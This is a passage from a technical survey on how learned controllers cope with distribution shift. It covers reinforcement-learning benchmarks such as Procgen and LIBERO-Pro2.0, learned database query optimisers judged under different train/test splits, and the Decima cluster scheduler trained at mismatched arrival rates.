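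Procgen's training levels are a random sample from the full range used for testing, so the test is in-distribution. Any gap between training and test scores comes from overfitting to the finite training sample. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the suite, reports heavy overfitting in most of the games. In some others, the gap was small only because agents did badly on both sets of levels.

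More training levels shrink the gap. According to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), minimising it takes over 10,000 levels in Procgen and about 1,000 in MiniGrid, a collection of simpler grid puzzles. Similarly, more traces should help an autoscaler that has memorised its 200 training traces, but they may not help one that faces a new kind of traffic.

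Random levels also make failures hard to explain. If an agent fails on a third of new levels, the cause might be extra enemies, unfamiliar backgrounds or longer routes, and the seed number doesn't show which. Kirk and colleagues note that a researcher who controls only the seed can vary only how many levels the agent trains on: one, a small set, or all of them except a held-out sample. They recommend the last option as the default throughout reinforcement learning, though they say it tests for little beyond memorisation. To study one factor, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or modify the generator to control that factor.

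### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that generate some details at random but let the researcher set the important factors directly. They give the example of a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training episodes, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Researchers can then run three separate tests:

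- Interpolation uses settings within the training set, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 1.
- Combinatorial interpolation pairs values that the agent has met separately but never together, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5.
- Extrapolation uses values outside the training ranges, such as friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5.

(Kirk and colleagues also define the second test geometrically, as the convex hull of the training settings. Their own example, 0.5 and 0.5, lies outside that hull, so the definition in words is the safer one.)

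A new combination of workload values can be harder to handle than either value alone. Suppose an autoscaler trains on arrival rates from 0.5 to 0.9 requests per second with the mean service time fixed at 0.5 seconds. It also trains on mean service times from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds with the arrival rate fixed at 0.5. In training, a single replica is therefore busy at most 60% of the time. If a test combines an arrival rate of 0.9 with a service time of 1.2, both values appeared in training, but work arrives at 108% of one replica's capacity. The autoscaler now has to add a replica, which it never needed to do in training.

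Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered scale to be easiest, new combinations of familiar categories and extrapolation along a scale to be harder, and extrapolation to a new category to be hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate correctly. Categories are difficult because they have no intermediate values. In the tests in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, for example, one factor can reverse the effect of the controller's actions, and its two settings usually need incompatible control rules.

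Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 varied the state and only 19 varied the dynamics, partly because it is easier to rearrange objects than to build an adjustable physics engine. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tests world models, which are learned simulators of an environment, by changing the physics and the form of the observations separately to find out which one limits reuse without further training.

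### Five components that can change

Wibowo and colleagues start from a single step of interaction. The system is in state *s*, the controller receives observation *o* and takes action *a*, and the system moves to state *s′* and returns reward *r*. The joint probability of these five quantities is a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor corresponds to a component that can change. The autoscaler examples below are illustrations. The last column gives the changes Wibowo and colleagues made in their experiments, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal.

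| Component | Example for an autoscaler | Change in the grid experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The hour starts with two replicas instead of five | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Observation | Utilisation readings become 10 points too low | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | Engineers round the network's numbers to run it on cheaper hardware | The program rounds the action scores before choosing |
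| Transition dynamics | The processor becomes faster | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Reward | A missed target costs twice as much | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, reaching the goal earns 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 |

The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen. Conditions differ between training and evaluation in the out-of-distribution regime, change during ongoing interaction in the non-stationary regime, and do both in the combined regime. A full description of a shift includes the regime and every component that changed.

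A shift requires a change in the rule that generates the data. If obstacles always move one cell per step, the scene keeps changing under the same rule, so there is no shift.

A shift can also leave the distribution of observations unchanged. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Then the probability falls to 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, although two components have changed. An operator who monitors only the distribution of readings could miss such a shift.

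Workload shift has no component of its own. If the state includes the current demand *z*, as in the input-driven model, the transition rule becomes

$$P(s', z' \mid s, z, a) = P_s(s' \mid s, a, z)\;P_z(z' \mid z)$$

This assumes that the next demand depends only on the current one. Otherwise, *z* has to include the history. The taxonomy counts a change in either factor as a change in transition dynamics, so it does not separate workload shift from system shift. The label can also depend on how engineers write the simulator. Wibowo and colleagues treat anything fixed at reset, such as a road layout, as part of the initial state. By that logic, the same workload shift would count as an initial-state shift in a simulator that loads a whole traffic trace at the start. For learned controllers, it is therefore worth keeping *P_s* and *P_z* separate and stating which one changed.

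### What happened in the grid

Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal. The agent saw only the area around it. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn from fresh experience. Each run lasted 400 episodes. After episode 250, the researchers changed one component, and learning continued. They repeated every condition five times and also ran each algorithm with no change.

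To score recovery, they rescale performance so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. *Z*_pre and *Z*_post are the averages before and after the shift, *Z*_min is the lowest value afterwards and *Z*_end is the last. *T* is the time needed to reach a target, here 0.90, after the low point. It equals the whole post-shift period *H* if the agent never reaches the target, and 0 if it needs no recovery. The first step adjusts the post-shift average towards the pre-shift one:

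$$Z_{final} = Z_{post} + \frac{1 - Z_{post}}{2 - Z_{post}}\,(Z_{pre} - Z_{post})$$

The shift adaptation score then combines this value with the end point and penalises slow recovery:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{final}\,Z_{end}}}{1 + \frac{T}{H}\,\big(1 - (Z_{end} - Z_{min})\big)\,(1 - Z_{end})}$$

When obstacles started to move, for example, DQN averaged 0.844 for *Z*_final and 0.912 for *Z*_end, fell to a low of 0.660, and took 91 of the 150 episodes to recover. These averages give a score of about 0.84, and the mean of the five separate scores was 0.837.

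The table shows the percentage of successful episodes among the 50 before the shift and the 150 after it, with the adaptation score in brackets.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 96 → 44 (0.530) | 81 → 56 (0.578) | 73 → 76 (0.733) |
| Transition dynamics | 96 → 80 (0.837) | 81 → 59 (0.446) | 73 → 46 (0.386) |
| Initial state | 96 → 55 (0.449) | 81 → 72 (0.716) | 73 → 59 (0.569) |
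| Policy implementation | 96 → 87 (0.756) | 81 → 82 (0.736) | 73 → 81 (0.777) |
| Reward | 96 → 75 (0.657) | 81 → 63 (0.605) | 73 → 68 (0.544) |

The algorithms' ranking depends on which component changes. DQN came first when the obstacles moved and last when the view shifted, while PPO did the reverse. The raw success rates after the shift show the same reversal, so it doesn't depend on the scoring formula. Smaller differences are less certain because results varied widely across the five runs.

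The adaptation score can be higher for a controller that lost more performance. Suppose two controllers drop to a success rate of 0.5 and stay there, one from 0.9 and the other from 0.55. The formula gives the first 0.38 and the second 0.34. Wibowo and colleagues sensibly advise reporting the score's parts alongside the total.

PPO's rise from 73% to 76% under the observation shift is also misleading, because PPO was still learning when the shift began. The published averages over all 400 episodes imply that its success rate in the same period would have been about 83% without the shift. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, recommend this kind of comparison with a control. They introduce the shift halfway through a test, run an unshifted copy alongside, and subtract the control's change from the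 shifted agent's change. PPO gained about 2 points with the shift and about 10 without it, so the shift lowered its success rate by roughly 8 points.

Fujimoto and colleagues also warn that a single average can hide a trend. DQN's average success rate was higher after the rounding change (87%) than after the obstacles started moving (80%). By the end of the runs, however, its success rate had fallen to 77% with the rounding change and risen to 91% with the moving obstacles.

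These experiments provide little evidence of how a frozen policy would perform after a change. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate shift in performance of at most 2 points, but they measured success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single new episode could not have moved it by more than that.

### Does robustness carry over?

For frozen policies, Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from two existing benchmarks. One of them, RL-ViGen, includes a simulated robot hand that works from camera images. A method called PIE-G succeeded in about 86% of attempts under training conditions. In the hardest tests, it still managed 60% with new colours but only 16% with a moved camera. Another method, SGQN, fell from about 89% to 32% with new colours and 51% with a moved camera. (The training figures are approximate, because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs.)

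In the other benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, a PPO policy for a simulated running robot earned a return of 5,751 without disturbances. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. Noise of that size may be a larger error for observations than for actions, so these results don't show that the policy was more sensitive to errors in its observations. Reversals in the ranking of two methods are better evidence, because both methods face the same changes.

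The reversals support Wibowo and colleagues' thesis that a policy robust to one source of shift may not be robust to another. Robustness to one source could still help predict robustness to another, but checking that requires testing many policies under many shifts.

### Changes before and during an episode

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which simulated robot arms follow written instructions to move objects on a table. It has 22 static shifts, which researchers set before an episode and keep for its whole length, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur partway through, for example after the robot has grasped an object. Only the static shifts fit the definition of a context, because runtime shifts change the conditions within an episode. For an autoscaler, a static shift would be an hour of unusually bursty traffic, and a runtime shift would be an hour in which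 traffic turns bursty after 20 minutes.

The benchmark was used to test 17 existing policies on eight held-out tasks. Every policy's success rate fell by an average of at least 25 percentage points under static shifts and at least 16 under runtime shifts. The table gives success rates for six of the policies. The last column shows results under one static shift, a fixed change to control timing, such as a delay.

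| Policy | No shift | Static average | Runtime average | Fixed timing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 2.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 4.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 0.8 |

Across all 17 policies, average success under static shifts correlates with average success under runtime shifts at 0.95, or at 0.87 without the two weakest policies. Part of this correlation reflects general competence, since a policy that is bad at the original tasks will also be bad at shifted ones. But the sizes of the drops in success also correlate, at 0.61, so a policy that holds up well under a broad set of static shifts will probably hold up fairly well under a broad set of runtime shifts.

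Results under individual shifts are much less predictable. MolmoAct2 has the best static average of all 17 policies but never succeeded under the timing change, where only LingBot-VA and X-VLA scored above 5%. An operator who expects delays in a control loop would learn more from the timing-change results than from the overall average.

The timing of a shift also matters. When researchers moved an object's target location, LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came before the episode and 29.2% if it came during it. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the change came before the episode and 60.8% when it came during it. The two camera results are not fully comparable, because a change made before the episode lasted throughout it, while a change made during it could be brief.

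Scores fell most when shifts were combined. Five policies scored 70% to 88% when only the way an object fitted into its container changed, and 87% to 99% when only its colour changed. When both changed, they scored 9% to 13%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as evidence that policies robust to separate shifts can fail when those shifts coincide.

All five policies succeeded about one time in eight on every combination that included the change of fit. The test set has eight tasks, so a simpler explanation may be that these combinations made seven of them nearly impossible. A matched reference trained on the combined tasks would help settle the question. Other combinations did little harm; the same policies scored 74% to 83% with a resized object and a new table texture.

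After further training on five types of shift, with ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, π0.5's average success on the benchmark's new tasks with those types of shift rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The gain was 76.5 points for obstacles in the robot's path but only 12.7 for camera changes, where π0.5 succeeded 20.8% of the time. Training on a type of shift may not make a controller robust to it.

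### Changing the physics

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* leaves out mass, friction and damping. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) varies these three, plus motor strength and the length of the robot's parts, in 18 simulated control tasks. It compares PPO with SAC, which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it.

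Each algorithm trained either on the normal physics or on one of four increasingly wide ranges of physical parameters. For mass, the narrowest range was 0.85 to 1.15 times normal and the widest was 0.5 to 1.8. The researchers then tested the policies, with no further training, on two fixed sets of 15 environments. One set stayed close to normal, while the other moved every parameter further from normal, with mass between 0.70 and 0.85 or between 1.15 and 1.30.

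The second set required policies trained on the narrowest range to extrapolate, while those trained on the two widest ranges only had to interpolate. The policies trained on the wide ranges still did not consistently perform better, and training on a wider range sometimes reduced performance. In the finger-spin task, policies trained on the narrowest range performed well with all three algorithms, even though the test lay outside that range. No algorithm had a consistent advantage.

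Hamed and colleagues present the returns only as box plots, so exact scores before and after the shift are not available. They tested only the best of the training runs, so the results don't show what an engineer should expect from a single run. Because all five parameters varied at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Their explanation is that a wide range makes the task harder to learn and gives the controller less experience of each condition. If training draws each parameter independently from the published ranges, only about 3% of environments in the second-widest range have all five parameters in the outer test region, and only 0.2% do in the widest. An engineer who widens the training range to cover a feared condition should therefore also check how often that condition occurs in training.

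## How the choice of held-out set changes the verdict: database query optimisers

Robotics researchers usually build new conditions to test a policy, while database researchers more often divide a fixed list of queries into a training set and a test set. How they divide the list can determine whether a learned controller appears to beat the hand-built one it is meant to replace.

### What a query optimiser decides

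A database query describes the result a user wants but not how to compute it. A search for romantic films with the keyword "love", for example, may have to combine five tables. The query optimiser chooses the order in which to join the tables, the method for each join, and whether to read each table in full or through an index. These choices form a plan. Every valid plan returns the same rows, but some take far longer than others. In *Balsa* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2022), six untrained agents each planned 94 queries. The median agent's plans took 45 times as long as those of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database with a hand-built optimiser.

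Yang and colleagues treat query planning as reinforcement learning. The state is a partial plan, an action adds a step to it, and the reward is the negative of the finished plan's running time. For a query that joins tables A, B, C and D, a neural network predicts the total running time if the plan starts by joining A and B, A and C, and so on. The optimiser keeps the starts with the lowest predicted times and extends them in the same way until the plan is complete. The optimiser is therefore a policy, each query is a workload instance, and the database is part of the system.

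Learned optimisers differ in how much of the planning they control. Balsa and an earlier system, Neo, build the whole plan. Neo first learns from PostgreSQL's plans, and Balsa from a simple formula that adds up the estimated sizes of intermediate results. Bao leaves the planning to PostgreSQL but can forbid certain join or scan methods for a given query. HybridQO suggests which tables to join first, lets PostgreSQL complete several plans and picks one. LEON enumerates very many plans and ranks them.

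### Three meanings of "unseen"

The standard test for these systems is the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries about a snapshot of the Internet Movie Database. The queries come from 33 templates, with two to six variants each. Variants of a template join the same tables in the same way but filter them differently. For example, one might select films made before 2000 and another films made in 2023.

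*Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2023) splits the benchmark in three different ways. The table shows where each split puts the variants of the first two templates in the paper's illustration.

| Split | What the test set contains | Test | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One variant of every template | 1b, 2d | 1a, 1c, 1d, 2a, 2b, 2c |
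| Random | A random fifth of the queries | 1c, 2b, 2d | 1a, 1b, 1d, 2a, 2c |
| Whole-template | Every variant of a random fifth of the templates | 2a, 2b, 2c, 2d | 1a, 1b, 1c, 1d |

In the leave-one-out split, an optimiser tested on query 1b has already trained on 1a, 1c and 1d. If a good join order for those queries also suits 1b, the optimiser can reuse it without having learned anything general about planning. The random split allows almost as much reuse. When one of a template's three variants is in a random test set of 23 queries, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. Only the whole-template split keeps familiar join structures out of the test. Lehmann and colleagues therefore expected leave-one-out to be the easiest split and whole-template the hardest.

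Copying from a sibling query does not always help, because the filters affect how many rows each step has to handle. When Lehmann and colleagues switched off two of PostgreSQL's scan methods, query 28a ran 5.5 times faster, but its sibling 28b ran 1.9 times slower.

All three splits are valid, but they support different claims. The leave-one-out test resembles the workload of a company dashboard that sends the same few forms of query with new dates and names. Analysts who write new kinds of query need an optimiser that passes the whole-template test. For a claim about new templates, each template counts as one independent observation, so holding out a fifth of the 33 templates gives only six or seven observations.

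### Results on each split

Lehmann and colleagues ran five learned optimisers and PostgreSQL on the same hardware, with three versions of each split. They counted inference time (the time a learned optimiser takes to choose its advice), PostgreSQL's planning time and the plan's execution time. Each time in the table is the total for a test set, averaged over the versions of a split where there is more than one.

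| Optimiser | Leave-one-out | Random | Whole-template |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | About 30 s of execution | 28 s of execution | The baseline for this column |
| Bao | About 30 s of execution, but 25% slower than PostgreSQL overall | 25 s of execution, with the gain lost to planning | Comparable to PostgreSQL on one version of three |
| HybridQO | Slightly faster overall, and significantly so on one version | Comparable, and significantly faster on one version | Comparable on all three versions |
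| Neo | 93 s | Comparable on two versions | Three test queries timed out on one version |
| Balsa | 134 s | Comparable on two versions | 15 queries timed out on one version |
| LEON | 58 s of execution after 9.6 hours of inference | Two timeouts, and 3.8 hours of inference | Comparable in execution time alone |

Whether planning time is counted matters as much as the choice of split. LEON was reasonably competitive on new templates when judged by execution time, but it took about six and a half hours to plan query 29a, which involves 17 tables. On the leave-one-out split, Bao's plans ran about as fast as PostgreSQL's, but its planning took 8.5 seconds longer.

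Balsa's 15 timeouts are also weaker evidence about generalisation than they appear, because some of them occurred on training queries. Those timeouts indicate a problem with training, regardless of how the policy performs on new queries.

The study gave some optimisers less training than their designers had intended. Bao's designers had trained it on 2,500 generated queries, but Lehmann and colleagues used only the benchmark's own training queries. They also limited LEON's training to 120 hours. The results therefore fairly show what these systems learn from 80 or 90 queries, but perhaps not what Bao could do with thousands. Neo's code was not public, so the study used a version written by Balsa's developers, which Neo's developers confirmed was suitable for benchmarking.

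### Why the "easy" split looked harder

Neo and Balsa were two to three times faster on the random split than on the leave-one-out split, which was supposed to be easier. Part of the difference comes from the size of the test sets. A leave-one-out test set has 33 queries and a random one has about 23, so if the queries are equally slow, the leave-one-out total should be about 1.4 times as long. PostgreSQL's own time hardly changed between the splits, which suggests that the test queries in the random split happened to suit Neo and Balsa better. A few very slow plans can also greatly increase a total, and three versions of a split are too few to average them out.

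The same problem affects models that estimate how many rows a join will produce. *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) reports that one estimator made larger errors on familiar join templates than on unfamiliar ones. The familiar set happened to contain the largest joins, which are the hardest to estimate.

Sulimov, Lehmann and Stockinger (2024), in *GenJoin*, divided the queries into three test sets for each type of split and trained a separate model for each set. The three sets together cover the whole benchmark, so every type of split produces a total over the same queries. The paper compares HybridQO with AutoSteer, a successor to Bao that can change more of PostgreSQL's settings, and with its own optimiser, GenJoin, which recommends a join method for each pair of tables. The table shows how many seconds each optimiser saved, excluding inference time, compared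 with PostgreSQL's total of 154 seconds.

| Optimiser | Leave-one-out | Random | Whole-template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenJoin | 50 | 53 | 49 |
| AutoSteer | −9 | −7 | −73 |
| HybridQO | −55 | −58 | −25 |

The first two columns are almost identical, as one would expect if nearly every random test query has a sibling in training. AutoSteer does better than HybridQO on the random split but worse on new templates, so the choice of split would have determined which one a researcher recommended. AutoSteer's three models varied so much on the whole-template split that its deficit against PostgreSQL was not statistically significant, and the size of that deficit is uncertain. HybridQO improved on new templates, so the "hard" split is not the hardest for every optimiser.

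AutoSteer had the same weakness on STACK, a benchmark of 16 query templates that uses data from question-and-answer websites. It saved 15 seconds on the leave-one-out split and about as much on the random split, but added 2 seconds on the whole-template split.

GenJoin's advantage over PostgreSQL looks robust to the choice of split, but less robust to whether inference time is counted. With inference included, its advantage on the Join Order Benchmark's leave-one-out split fell from 50 seconds to 24. On STACK, PostgreSQL needed 81 seconds for the whole workload and GenJoin spent about 24 on inference, so GenJoin no longer beat PostgreSQL on any of the three splits. The abstract's claim that GenJoin consistently outperforms PostgreSQL on both benchmarks holds only if inference time is excluded. GenJoin did win on the 19 slowest STACK queries with inference included, because better plans can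 save enough time on long queries to offset inference.

Sulimov and colleagues had also hoped to test an optimiser named COOOL, but its published code lacked the training scripts. The COOOL team declined to supply them, explaining that their paper's results "cannot be obtained via re-training".

### The splits that optimisers' designers chose

Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2019) trained their optimiser, Neo, on a random 80% of the queries in the Join Order Benchmark and tested it on the rest. Neo's plans took about 60% as long as PostgreSQL's. They acknowledged that this did not necessarily show that Neo could handle a completely new query, so they wrote 24 more, known as Ext-JOB, that shared no filters or join structures with the original 113. On these, Neo still matched or beat the built-in optimisers of four database systems when it used its most detailed description of the data.

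Adding Ext-JOB was commendable, but Lehmann and colleagues object that it changes more than the join structure. Its queries also sort and group their results, which the original queries do not. Sorting tends to favour plans that use merge joins, so an optimiser that generally chooses merge joins could gain an advantage even if it had not generalised to the new join structures.

Yang and colleagues tested Balsa on several held-out sets, with PostgreSQL as the baseline:

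- On 19 random queries, Balsa's plans were 1.7 times as fast as PostgreSQL's, and Bao's were 1.8 times as fast.
- On the 19 slowest queries, Balsa's were 1.3 times as fast and Bao's 1.1 times.
- On the 20 queries from the four slowest templates, Balsa's were 1.5 times as fast.
- On Ext-JOB, neither Balsa nor a re-implementation of Neo beat PostgreSQL, though both came close.

Bao was slightly ahead on the random queries and Balsa on the slow ones. The slow split is useful because its 19 queries took up 98 of the 142 seconds PostgreSQL needed for the whole benchmark. But it doesn't necessarily test unfamiliar queries, because variants of a slow query can remain in the training set.

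Differences in the test set and baseline may help explain why Balsa succeeded on four held-out templates but later timed out. The four formed a single test set and were the slowest templates, where a better plan can save the most time. Balsa's experiments also used a PostgreSQL baseline without the two scan methods that Lehmann and colleagues later switched back on. Neither result reliably estimates average performance on new templates.

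Yang and colleagues improved performance on Ext-JOB by merging the plans that eight separately trained agents had tried, training a new agent on them, and then training it further on the original benchmark. The new agent ran the Ext-JOB queries 20% faster than PostgreSQL without having trained on any of them. An agent trained on only one agent's plans, with the same further training, was still slower than PostgreSQL. This suggests that training on a wide variety of plans for familiar queries can help with unfamiliar ones.

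Practice has remained mixed since then. *Delta* (2025) randomly splits the Join Order Benchmark into 94 training and 19 test queries, but holds out whole templates on other workloads. *LQRS* (2025) trains on 1,000 queries generated from a benchmark's templates and, for the Join Order Benchmark, tests on the original 113 queries. This provides more training data, but with the same join structures as the test queries. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) repeats its random split 50 times. This makes the results depend less on any one split, but queries from the same template can still appear in both the training and test sets every time.

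Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *RELOAD*, compared results query by query and found that Balsa failed to beat PostgreSQL on 15 of the benchmark's 26 test queries. Total runtime can hide such losses, because one large saving on a slow query can outweigh many small delays on fast ones.

*When Is One Query per Template Enough?* (2026) takes models that predict a query's running time and tests them on new machines. On templates missing from the training data, even a reference model retrained on the new machine had errors of 1.76 to 2.11 on one standard benchmark and 2.52 to 2.99 on another, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Rescaling the old model's predictions by the new machine's relative speed gave errors at most 12% larger than the retrained model's. Most of the error therefore came from the new templates, and very little from the new machine.

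### Familiar queries on changed data

A query can also become unfamiliar because the database has changed. This is a system shift, since the queries stay the same. Bao's designers hoped to handle it by describing plans by their row counts and costs, without naming the tables. When the database grows, PostgreSQL updates its statistics, and Bao receives the new numbers.

Lehmann and colleagues tested this by deleting a random half of the films in the database, along with the records that depended on them. They trained one set of Bao models on the half-sized database and another on the full database, then compared the plans both sets produced for the full database. The second set is the reference, since it was trained and tested on the same database.

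Some queries ran much slower with the models trained on half the data than with the reference. Query 31c took 8.4 seconds instead of 0.35, and query 17a took 12.2 seconds instead of 2.7. On query 16b, one of the four half-data models timed out and the other three were 19 seconds slower than the reference. A few queries improved, including 7c, which ran 1.9 times faster. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the slowdowns mainly to row counts larger than any in training. They conclude that up-to-date statistics are not enough without retraining, though they report results for individual queries and not for the whole workload.

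### NeurBench and the drift factor

Halving a database is one change of one size. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeurBench*, wanted to vary the amount of change continuously. They measure it with a drift factor based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the old distribution, *P′* the new one and *M* their average, the factor is

$$d(P, P') = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P'\,\|\,M)}{\ln 2}$$

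where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose half of a workload's queries use join pattern A and half use B. If the shares change to 90% and 10%, the drift factor is about 0.15. If B disappears and a new pattern C takes its place, the factor is 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues compute a workload's drift factor from a table that lists each query's join pattern, its filters and the time since the previous query. For a database, they treat the columns as independent and multiply their separate distributions. This makes the factor easy to compute, but the factor doesn't reflect correlations between columns or the size of the database, both of which matter to an optimiser. If romantic films stopped having romantic keywords while the totals for each genre and keyword stayed the same, the drift factor would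 be zero. Deleting a random half of the films leaves the distributions almost unchanged, so the drift factor would be close to zero, even though this shift made query 31c 24 times slower.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with both problems outside the formula. They generated altered databases with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, and trained it to preserve correlations between columns. To check whether its output was realistic, they trained it on film data from 2013 to 2016 and used it to generate a database for 2017. Learned optimisers slowed down by similar amounts on the generated database and the real one. They also varied database size separately and found that drift had worse effects on larger databases.

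The main experiment tested Bao, Balsa and Lero, all trained on the original film data, at drift factors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Execution times rose with drift for all three. Lero gives PostgreSQL altered row-count estimates to obtain several plans, then ranks them. Its score for placing the best plan among its top three fell from 0.65 to 0.39 at a drift of 0.5, and about two-thirds of that loss had already occurred at 0.1, where the score was 0.48.

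Balsa's running times worsened most, although Bao's predictions deteriorated more. At a drift of 0.3, the typical ratio between predicted and true running times had risen from 1.18 to 2.06 for Bao and from 1.72 to 2.16 for Balsa. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Bao's reliance on PostgreSQL to build the plan, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. On query 10c, Bao changed its advice to PostgreSQL after the drift, while Balsa produced the same plan. The running times exclude planning, so they show how well the plans performed after the drift but not whether an operator would have saved time overall.

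To study workload drift, Zhao and colleagues changed the join patterns in the training queries and always tested on the original benchmark. This was sensible, because harder test queries could not then explain a slower result. Balsa again lost the most performance.

Since the optimisers reacted differently to drift, Zhao and colleagues also built a router that picks one of them for each query. At a drift of 0.5, it was 15% faster than PostgreSQL, with no retraining of the optimisers. But the router's training data included running times at that drift, as well as at 0.1 and 0.3. On three altered databases that were not in its training data, its best result was a 12% gain.

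## What happens when the workload changes and the system does not

Workload shift is easier to study on its own in schedulers and autoscalers than in query optimisers, because a simulator can keep the machines fixed while the traffic changes speed or pattern. Deleting half of a database, by contrast, changes the system that the query optimiser controls. The results for schedulers and autoscalers depend heavily on which traffic a policy was trained on and what the researchers compared it with.

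### How Decima schedules jobs

Spark is a widely used system for processing large data sets on a cluster. It divides each job into stages, some of which have to wait for others, and each stage into tasks that can run in parallel. A scheduler decides which stage to run next and how many executors (slots that each run one task at a time) the job may hold. Choosing the number of executors is difficult because adding more eventually stops making the job faster. One database query on 100 gigabytes of data kept speeding up until it had about 40 parallel tasks, while another on the same amount of data gained little beyond 20.

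Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, trained a scheduler called Decima to make both decisions. For each stage *v*, a neural network computes a list of numbers, *e_v*, that summarises the stage and everything waiting for it:

$$e_v = g\left(\sum_{u \in \text{children}(v)} f(e_u)\right) + x_v$$

The features *x_v* include the number of tasks left in the stage and their average duration. The children of *v* are the stages that cannot start until *v* has finished, and *f* and *g* are small neural networks. Decima starts with the last stages of a job and works backwards, so the numbers for an early stage can reflect all the work that depends on it. It then summarises each job and the whole cluster in the same way.

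Decima uses these summaries to score every stage that is ready to run, then picks one at random, favouring high scores. It uses another score to set the maximum number of executors for the job. Decima applies the same small networks to every stage and job, so it can handle any number of jobs with only 12,736 parameters.

The training penalty is the time since the last decision multiplied by the number of unfinished jobs. By Little's law, the average number of jobs in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time a job spends in it. The workload fixes the arrival rate, so a policy that keeps fewer jobs in the system also completes them sooner on average.

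Mao and colleagues trained Decima in a simulator whose predicted job times were, on average, within 9% of those on a real shared cluster. During training, they replayed each arrival sequence several times with different scheduling decisions, so that Decima's decisions would not be credited for results that came from an easy sequence.

Decima did well on new samples of familiar traffic. On a real 25-machine cluster, it scheduled 1,000 database queries that arrived over 12 hours in a sequence it had not trained on. Their mean completion time was 29% lower than under the best hand-written heuristic, which sets each job's share of the executors based on its total work. The researchers tuned that heuristic separately for each experiment. In a simulation of about 20,000 jobs from one month at a large company, policies trained on the first half of the month beat the best heuristic by 5% to 12% on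 the second half.

### Training at the wrong arrival rate

Mao and colleagues created a workload shift by changing how often jobs arrived. They trained policies with average gaps between arrivals of 42 to 75 seconds and tested them with an average gap of 45 seconds. The table gives mean completion times. Its last two columns are calculated from the published means and spreads.

| Scheduler | Completion time (s) | Compared with the heuristic | Extra time over the matched reference (s) | Test runs needed |
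|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best heuristic | 91.2 ± 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Decima trained at 45 seconds | 65.4 ± 28.7 | 28% shorter | 0 | 8 |
| Decima trained at 75 seconds | 104.8 ± 37.6 | 15% longer | 39.4 | 41 |
| Decima trained on a mixture | 82.3 ± 31.2 | 10% shorter | 16.9 | 74 |
| Decima trained on a mixture and told the average gap | 76.6 ± 33.4 | 16% shorter | 11.2 | About 30 |

The policy trained at 45 seconds is the reference because it trained on the target workload, and it clearly outperformed the heuristic. Jobs took 60% longer with the policy trained at 75 seconds than with the reference, so that policy did worse than the heuristic.

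In the 12-hour test, a job arrived about every 43 seconds and the load was about 85%. If the same jobs arrived every 75 seconds, the load would be about 49%. A policy trained on such a quiet cluster can probably give a job more executors than it uses well, because few other jobs are waiting for them. On a busy cluster, that allocation delays other jobs. Mao and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that the policy had learned the arrival pattern it was trained on.

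The comparison is also demanding if the researchers tuned the heuristic for this test as they did for the others. The heuristic would then have been adapted to the 45-second workload, and the policy trained on a mixture still had a lower mean.

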